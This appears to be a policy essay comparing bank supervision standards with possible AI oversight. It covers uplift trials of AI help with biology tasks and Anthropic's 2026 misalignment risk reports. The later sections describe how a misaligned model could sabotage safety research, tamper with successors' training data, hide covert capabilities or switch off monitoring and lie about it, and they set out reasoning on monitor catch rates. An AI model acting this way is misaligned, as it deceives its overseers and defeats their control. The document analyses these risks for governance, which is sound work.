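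At a section 8 hearing, the supervisor must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. According to the Federal Register, it may issue a temporary order before the hearing if a bank's practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, drain its assets or earnings, or weaken it before the case ends.

### How close the harm must be

In 1966 the savings-bank regulator John Horne defined an unsafe practice for Congress as imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. A bank that lent most of its money to one property developer could fit that definition even if the developer had never missed a payment.

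Courts have disagreed about how close the harm must be. In *Groos National Bank* (1978), a federal appeals court said that Congress had left the "progressive definition" of unsafe practices to the agencies' expertise. Three years later, in *Gulf Federal*, the same court called Horne's definition authoritative but did not let his former agency extend it. The agency had argued that the public might lose confidence in a savings association because of how it treated its customers. The court replied that this argument concerned the fairness of the association's contracts, not its financial soundness, and so would lead to "open-ended supervision".

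Other appeals courts have described unsafe practices as those that "threaten the financial integrity" of a bank or pose an abnormal risk to its financial stability. A practice that risked an unusual loss the bank could easily absorb would meet Horne's definition but might not count as unsafe in those courts.

### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. Federal insurance did not cover most of the deposits, and the bank invested them mainly in long-term securities.

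Such securities lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 20% less once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can avoid the loss by holding the bond for the full ten years, but only if its depositors leave their money in the bank. In 2022 rates rose quickly, and the bank's depositors began withdrawing money.

On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and was looking for new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

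The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work that spring. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Six dated from November 2021 and concerned liquidity, the ability to raise cash quickly. Three more, from May 2022, concerned governance and risk management.

Examiners were slower to object to the interest-rate risk. The bank measured this risk partly by calculating how far the economic value of its equity would fall if rates rose, and it set a limit on that fall. The economic value of equity is the present value of everything the bank owned minus the present value of everything it owed. The bank had exceeded its limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners could see breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they gave only written advice and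 spoken remarks.

### The change to the model

In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach by changing its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because other funding costs more. The longer those deposits stay, the more they offset the losses on the bonds.

A hypothetical bank shows how much this can matter. It has $100 million in assets and $92 million in deposits, leaving $8 million in equity. Under its own limit, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates must not cut its equity by more than 25%. Such a rise would reduce the value of the assets by about $5 million and the present value of the deposits by about 1% for each year the bank expects them to stay.

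| Assumed life of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits owed | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0 million | $1.84 million | $3.16 million, or 39.5% (over the limit) |
| 4 years | $5.0 million | $3.68 million | $1.32 million, or 16.5% (within the limit) |

Both rows describe the same bank with the same bonds and the same customers.

Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers judged the change poorly supported in *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of their review (SVBFG was the bank's parent company). Many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. The bank had not checked its model's earlier forecasts against what happened. It was also removing its hedges, the contracts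 that protected it against rising rates. The change brought the measure back within its limit only briefly.

The bank treated its liquidity problem in a similar way. At the end of August 2022, its stress test showed it would be about $18 billion short in a 30-day crisis. In October its managers changed two assumptions, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about this and planned to look into it in 2023.

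Real results finally discredited the interest-rate model. It had predicted that the bank's net interest income would increase, but the income fell. In November 2022 examiners called the simulations unreliable in an MRA. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for market risk, but the bank failed before they finished doing so.

### Why the findings did not lead to action in time

The supervisors had legal grounds to act. From July 2022 a federal regulation required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to get through its own 30-day stress test, and it apparently did not. Breaking a regulation is a separate ground for enforcement, so the supervisors would not have needed to prove an unsafe practice. But both they and the bank described the shortfall as "operational", and the supervisors kept rating the bank's liquidity satisfactory. The reviewers thought the supervisors should have demanded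 immediate action.

The delay was partly due to how much evidence the supervisors thought they needed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof, although no formal policy required it. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had felt they needed "ironclad assessments" of what had already gone wrong and had thought too little about what could go wrong next. They spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement to make the bank fix its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

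Past ratings also slowed supervisors down. The bank had received a satisfactory rating in July 2021, and four months later staff doubted they could reasonably change that rating so soon, even though they considered all six liquidity findings fundamental. They put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

The review is a supervisor's account of its own failure, and the reviewers admitted that a single event makes it hard to separate the causes. Faster action might not have saved the bank from a run that threatened to take about 85% of its deposits in two days. The Federal Reserve inspector general's separate *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also blamed managers who pursued growth without adequate controls. Still, the supervisors had access to the bank, evidence of serious problems and the power to act. The bank carried on as before while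 they collected more evidence, whereas a company that needed permission to operate would have had a reason to act quickly.

### The 2026 rule

In August 2026 two agencies defined an unsafe practice by regulation for the first time: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. Under the rule, which took effect on 2 November, imprudent conduct is an unsafe practice only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so if it continues, or is likely to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

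The rule sets a lower threshold for matters requiring attention (MRAs) than for unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains both tests to banks. The tests differ from Horne's definition mainly in how probable the harm must be.

| | Horne's definition (1966) | Unsafe practice (2026) | MRA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same | The same, or a violation of banking law |
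| Chance of future harm | Possible | Likely | Reasonable to expect under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions |
| Kind of harm | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance funds | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund | The same as for an unsafe practice; a violation of law needs no such harm |
| Result | The supervisor may bring charges | The supervisor may bring charges | The bank must correct the problem |

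For smaller weaknesses, examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. They cannot turn it into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for several years. Failing to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice.

The agencies wanted examiners to spend less time on policies and paperwork and more on threats to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank gives some support for this, since the reviewers also found that supervisors had concentrated on oversight requirements instead of the underlying risks. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs under the rule, saving banks more than $100 million a year. It accepts that examiners could discover some risks later, and that a bank could fail as a result, but considers this unlikely.

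The agencies say the new MRA test could have addressed the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. Throughout 2022, examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable, so a bank's vulnerability to one could have justified an MRA. That is plausible, but the bank already had plenty of findings and lacked a supervisor who would enforce them. For enforcement, "likely" is a stricter standard than Horne's "possible". The earliest warning signs were also procedural, such as missing checks on forecasts and unexplained risk limits. Under the 2026 rule, an examiner who noticed them in 2020 would have had to connect them to material financial harm or issue only an observation.

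The rule would not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank. It was a state-chartered bank that belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so its federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, which did not join the other two agencies in adopting the rule.

### The refusal to put a number on "likely"

The OCC and the FDIC asked the public whether "likely" should mean some minimum chance, such as 10% or 51%. Several commenters wanted it to mean more likely than not. Others thought no one could credibly calculate such a figure, and the agencies agreed. The agencies required harm to be more than speculative or merely possible, but set no percentage because a number built on subjective assumptions would give "a false sense of precision". They also declined to write a burden of proof for examiners into the rule. Examiners must use "objective facts and sound reasoning" and tell the bank the basis for their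 conclusion.

At a hearing, the supervisor would have to prove that harm was "likely", not that it would occur. If a judge took "likely" to mean a chance of at least 40%, the supervisor would have to show that the chance of harm was, more likely than not, at least 40%. It would not have to show that harm was more likely than not to occur. Since the rule gives no figure, the bank and its supervisor can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

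Some commenters objected that the rule would miss harms that are improbable but severe. Suppose a practice has a 5% chance each year of destroying a bank. The chance of failure is about 40% within ten years and just over half within fourteen. Whether failure counts as likely therefore depends on how far ahead the supervisor looks, and the agencies refused to set a period. They said the right period depends on the facts, including how large and how certain the harm would be. An examiner could therefore argue for looking further ahead when the possible harm is very large.

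The objectors also pointed out that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent. The Federal Reserve had learned a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. An internal review found that supervisors had paid too little attention to improbable, severe events.

The agencies replied that "likely" struck the right balance and that examiners could issue an MRA at a lower probability. They also kept the separate test for the insurance fund, which requires only that a risk of loss be likely, not the loss itself. Their example is a bank without a proper plan for raising cash in an emergency. It might be healthy in ordinary times, but a crisis would be more likely to destroy it. This answers part of the objection, but only for disasters that would cost the insurance fund money.

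### How banks must justify their own models

Silicon Valley Bank made mistakes that supervisors had warned about since 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", meaning that informed and objective people look for a model's weaknesses and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The bank's financial risk group did more to cooperate with the business than to challenge it. Internal auditors found incorrect data and weak controls in the interest-rate models but lacked the influence to get them fixed.

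Banks are also supposed to compare their forecasts with what happens. If a model predicts that 1% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. If there are 150 defaults, either the model was wrong or something like a recession hit many borrowers at once. Either way, the bank would know within a year that it had a problem.

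The third safeguard is to limit how the bank uses a model. A model that predicts defaults well among salaried workers may do badly with people who have just started a company, so the bank should analyse the new use before relying on the model for it. If the bank urgently needs a model it has not yet validated, it can restrict how much business depends on the model and watch the results more closely.

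In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps all three safeguards but is less specific about how banks should apply them. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers only complex quantitative models. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the industry had complained that supervisors applied the old guidance too rigidly, especially at community banks.

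The agencies also promised not to criticise a bank simply for departing from the new guidance, although they may still act if poor management of a model leads to an unsafe practice. Under this promise and the August rule, an examiner who finds that nobody at a bank supervised by the OCC or FDIC has compared a model's forecasts with what actually happened cannot rely on that omission alone, and has to explain how it could damage the bank's finances.

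SR 26-2 covers AI other than generative AI, which produces material such as text and code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies said they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and left each bank to decide on suitable controls. The law firm Davis Polk reported that the agencies had committed to a public request for information about AI. The request was still at the planning stage in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

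### Two obstacles for AI

An AI developer might find the bank standard less burdensome than the other two, because it requires neither controlled trials nor a validated physical model before the business can operate. A supervisor could use any relevant evidence, including failed tests and internal messages. Some proposals for supervising AI developers, and bills to place government evaluators inside their companies, would give supervisors access to this evidence. But the supervisor would also need something to compare the developer's conduct with.

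Bank examiners can rely on generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The OCC and the FDIC together supervise nearly 3,700 institutions, and they can compare how those institutions lend and which ones lose money. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so if none of them tests for a particular danger, skipping that test is normal practice. The banking agencies reserve the right to call even a widespread practice imprudent, but they have a long record of bank failures to support such a judgment. SR 26-2 shows how hard it would be to define prudent practice for AI. Agencies that had supervised banks' models for years were not ready to describe sound management of generative AI, even inside a bank.

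Congress could have an agency write the standards first, as it did for banks. The law requires bank supervisors to issue safety-and-soundness standards. An AI agency could begin with practices that are easy to defend, such as retesting a model after retraining it, but it would have few past failures to learn from for the most serious dangers.

The other obstacle is that the standard covers only harm to the bank itself. The 2026 rule defines harm as financial losses or damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Some commenters wanted the agencies to consider harm to consumers and the wider financial system as well. The agencies declined, though they can act on consumer harm that threatens the bank's finances or breaks the law. A bank's finances are a reasonable if imperfect guide to the danger for others, because depositors and their insurer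 suffer when a bank fails. An AI developer's finances are a worse guide, because its model could help someone break into a hospital's computers while the developer remained highly profitable.

A large company can also do a great deal of damage with little effect on its own accounts. The OCC and the FDIC faced a similar problem when they considered applying the rule to individual bankers. One employee's misconduct, even if it caused a sizeable loss, would rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so the employee could have escaped punishment because of the bank's size. The agencies therefore left individuals under the older standards.

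If developers had to pay for the damage their models caused, that damage would show up in their accounts only up to the amount they could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A supervisor who looked only at the company's finances would miss at least nine-tenths of the expected damage.

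A legislature could rewrite the standard to count harm to the public. But if it kept the word "likely", the supervisor could not stop a practice that carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, because it would have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

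## Randomised trials of AI assistance

To prove that a model made a catastrophe likely, a supervisor would need to know how much the model could help someone trying to cause one. Researchers can measure some of this in uplift trials, which randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. They have already run several, so the kind of evidence that drug law requires could be gathered for AI.

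### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran what was then the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants were 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who worked there for eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous answers.

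The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, which was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results leaned in favour of the AI group. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step in 21 cases. Using a statistical model of all five tasks together, they estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

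The researchers chose that last analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the FDA would give it little weight as proof that a drug worked. The FDA is strict about such findings because a company may be fooling itself about a benefit. A safety reviewer should take them more seriously, since ignoring them could mean missing a real harm.

The main result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and experienced forecasters before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

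### The trial as the FDA might judge it

The FDA's seven features of an adequate and well-controlled investigation fit this trial fairly well.

| Feature | What the researchers did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Registered the main measure before the start and the detailed analysis before learning who had used AI | Yes, with some later changes |
| Comparison | Gave the second group the internet alone | Yes |
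| Selection | Accepted only people with little or no laboratory experience | Yes for novices; attackers may differ |
| Assignment | Had an independent statistician allocate people at random | Yes |
| Blinding | Hid the groups from assessors and analysts, but could not hide them from participants | Partly |
| Measurement | Tested samples with instruments against written criteria | Yes, though they lowered one pass mark after the study |
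| Analysis | Included all 153 people, counting the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as failures | Yes |

An FDA reviewer would ask why the researchers lowered the pass mark. The researchers said the original was unrealistic given the materials they had supplied. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to data with very few successes. They made both changes before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

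Blinding is a harder problem because participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who do may try harder or rely on it too much. The FDA has the same concern about walking tests in which patients can tell that they are on the drug. The two groups here reported similar effort and frustration, which is somewhat reassuring. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and found that they could blind the graders but usually not the participants.

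The trial did not meet the FDA's separate requirement for a standardised product. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, well into the trial. Hong and colleagues therefore tested access to the leading models of that summer and could not determine what any single model contributed.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task without AI and 10% complete it with AI. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

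n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much the results would vary by chance, and the last one is the size of the rise. A slightly more exact formula gives 435, or 870 people in all. The same formula gives these figures for other effects:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
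|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 49 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, a gap large enough to detect with about 75 people in each group. They calculated that, because so few participants succeeded, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

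A null result from a trial of this size does not show that uplift is absent. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The FDA's 2008 diabetes guidance addressed the same difficulty by limiting the upper end of the confidence interval. If an AI regulator used its limit of 1.8, this trial would have too little data. If 6% of each group succeeded, a developer would need about 350 people per group to meet that limit, and about 1,750 per group to meet the stricter limit of 1.3.

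Even a small rise in the success rate could matter. If 200 people attempted a task that 5% of them could do alone, and AI raised that share to 10%, ten more would succeed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims that AI has an effect. The stricter threshold is sensible for a company advertising a productivity tool, but it would not make such a trial more cautious when the developer hopes to find no uplift. The developer would be more likely to find none, unless it also raised the number of people in each group from 435 to about 740. It helps to report what a trial could have detected, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, recommends.

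Trials with hundreds of people are feasible. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors put its cost at $1.9 million in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of people, a trial with 870 people would cost about $11 million, which is less than the $19 million median for a pivotal drug trial.

Education researchers already work on a larger scale. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 university students. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when sections of the same course were compared, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the 36th percentile. The trial was less precise than the number of students suggests, because students in a section share an instructor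 and there were only 30 instructors. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reports that the number of papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education rose from 20 in March to 52 in November.

### Trials of written work

Much smaller trials have found large effects when participants only had to write something. Anthropic ran one on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the company compares AI with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to get.

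The plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group's. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called the model's performance "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier models.

Groups of ten are enough to detect a gap that large because a score carries more information than a pass or a fail. If the graders had only passed or failed each plan, and everyone in an internet group of ten had failed, at least five of ten people with Claude would have had to pass for the difference to be statistically significant. But the score is only a surrogate endpoint, so a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work.

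Amazon later ran a much larger trial of one of its own models before release, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 non-experts and divided them among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each scenario, some people planned without the model, some planned with it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their work. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

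The researchers decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. The model met this threshold in one of the four domains. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer met the threshold when retested. This is close to how a drug trial works, because the company cannot adjust the threshold after seeing the data. But each domain had only about 130 people in three groups, so the three negative findings are weaker evidence than the positive one.

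*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices also did better with AI on computer-based biology problems, with their accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times as accurate; the paper's figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain when people had to carry out the work in a laboratory. A developer that tested only written answers could therefore overstate how much its model helped novices in 2025.

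### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Because the same people worked both ways, differences in skill mattered less, and a small group could produce a usable result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

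METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of those programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers avoided working without AI. Some refused to join if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

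The missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have saved the most time, so the true gain was probably larger than the trial showed. A drug trial would have the same bias if the patients most likely to benefit refused to join because they might get a placebo. The problem may already have affected the 2025 trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled keeping important or daunting tasks out of it.

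Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest figures, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been about their speed. The FDA gives testimonials no weight for much the same reason, which is that people can misjudge how much something has helped them.

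Participants who agree to work without AI may still end up using it, because search engines now include AI answers and they can use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, but four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

### Outdated models and stand-in attackers

Companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, by its senior author's count. The 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers ask the developer to keep one version available until they finish, because the model may otherwise change without notice. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. Keeping the version fixed lets researchers measure the effect of one unchanged model, but few people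 may still be using that model when the results come out.

The laboratory trial's null result already looks dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with other researchers to review the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on computer-based work, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift.

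Developers would most like to find that a model gave no dangerous help, but as models improve, that finding becomes weaker evidence about new models with each release. Evidence that an old model did give dangerous help remains a good reason to worry about new ones.

Volunteers also differ from attackers. Hong and colleagues gave their novices four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might have more skill and could spend months learning to get better answers from AI. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The senior author says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. A trial that tests only one route to a harm also cannot rule out uplift on another.

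Linking a trial's result to the harm itself still depends on opinion. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That may be reasonable, but no trial has tested it.

### Ways to keep trials current

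The senior author proposes a large trial about twice a year, or continuously if the risk grows, with new participants joining as new models appear. Each trial would cover several models and check whether the quicker tests that developers run between trials still predict what people can do. A permanent team could reuse its laboratory, tasks and procedures. The first trial took four people more than a year, and the author considers a shortage of capable staff a bigger obstacle than money.

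This would work best for models that a company can still control after release. If a trial finds uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model offered through its own service, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

Testing a class of models together is cheaper than testing each one, but the result is an average for the class. To compare two models, researchers would need enough people using each one. Products that look alike can also have very different effects. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one AI tutor that seemed to help struggling pupils aged about 11 to 14 with mathematics and another that lowered university students' grades. A developer that relied on a trial of someone else's model would have to explain why its own should behave the same way, much as a drug company does when it cites trials of a related drug.

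METR suggests addressing the recruitment problem with shorter trials and higher pay, or by giving all participants the same fixed tasks so that they cannot hold any back. Researchers could also compare a new model with an older one, since people who refuse to work without AI might accept last year's version. Anthropic has made such comparisons. One of the two uplift trials listed in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview was on writing virology protocols. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

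Finding no difference from an older model is reassuring only if the older model was safe. Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models raised people's success rate by a fifth, the rate would end at about two and a half times its starting level, though each comparison with the previous model might look harmless. Researchers would still need to include a group without AI in some trials, or keep one older model as a fixed comparison.

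### Harms that trials of users would miss

An uplift trial measures what people do with a model. However many volunteers take part, it cannot show whether a model working on its own would switch off its monitoring software or lie about what it had done. Researchers have to test the model itself to find that out.

Randomised trials are also poorly suited to measuring harms that spread through a whole society. If AI-written propaganda changed how people voted, it would reach the comparison group too, through friends and the news. Researchers can measure whether one conversation changes one person's mind, but measuring the effect on a whole country this way would require a similar country without AI for comparison.

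Randomised trials also can't practically detect very rare harms. If a model enabled one user in a million to kill thousands of people, a trial would need about three million participants to have a 95% chance of including even one such user. That user would also have to volunteer and behave as usual while researchers watched.

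## Developers' risk reports and safety cases

Frontier developers rely on argument to assess risks that uplift trials cannot measure. In their risk reports, they draw conclusions from test results, experience with earlier models and descriptions of their own precautions. These reports are the closest thing AI has to the safety analysis in a reactor application, except that the developer writes the analysis, judges it and decides what to do next.

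Anthropic's series of risk reports began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Four months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the estimate to "low".

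### What Anthropic claimed in August 2026

The August report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), AI that speeds up or takes over research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic developed its argument most fully for misalignment. That argument applies to Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, which the company called Model 2, as they were on 15 July 2026. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

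Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe from inside an organisation. For example, the model could do safety research badly on purpose, tamper with the data used to train its successors, or distort decisions inside a government. The company then asks how likely a model is to be misaligned, how much harm that would do, and whether anyone would stop the harm in time.

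| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Would Anthropic stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known: bad behaviour that staff have already seen | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

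For the worst case, severe misalignment in most situations, Anthropic relies mainly on arguments that no such misalignment exists. It judges this misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two arguments, its record with earlier models and its alignment assessment, which tests the models' tendencies. It judges the misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on two others. The first is that when researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the misbehaviour was easy to spot. The second is that the company doubts its normal training would produce a model that behaved well throughout training and badly afterwards. Taking all four arguments together, Anthropic concludes that the misalignment is "very unlikely".

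Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Several of Anthropic's arguments, however, rest on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's checks without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, a good track record, an assessment that found no problems and monitoring that raised no alarms are all much less reassuring.

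Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that if the models lack strong covert capabilities, there is a 1% chance of hidden, severe misalignment and a 30% chance that nobody stops the harm, so the chance of both is 0.3%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the models do have those capabilities, and that the two figures would then be 10% and 90%. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.3% plus 0.1 × 9%, or about 1.2%, and about three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the models have those capabilities.

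Anthropic expects to stop most harm because a model would probably have to make repeated attempts, and the company would need to catch it only once. If monitors had a 30% chance of catching each attempt, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. This reasoning doesn't cover cases where a single attempt could do irreversible damage, so Anthropic addresses those separately.

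The company also claims that its eight routes cover the problem well enough, and that nobody is likely to deliberately engineer misalignment without being caught. The first claim is hard to support with evidence because it rests on having looked carefully for other routes, and a careful search can still miss some, as reactor engineers' did before Three Mile Island.

Anthropic states its main claims in words like "unlikely" rather than percentages, and it acknowledges several weaknesses. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly as developers train larger ones, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and misalignment limited to particular situations might be harder to find. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the risk rating at "low". It attributed the earlier change from "very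 low" to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR reviewed two parts of the August report under very different conditions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the misalignment argument using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

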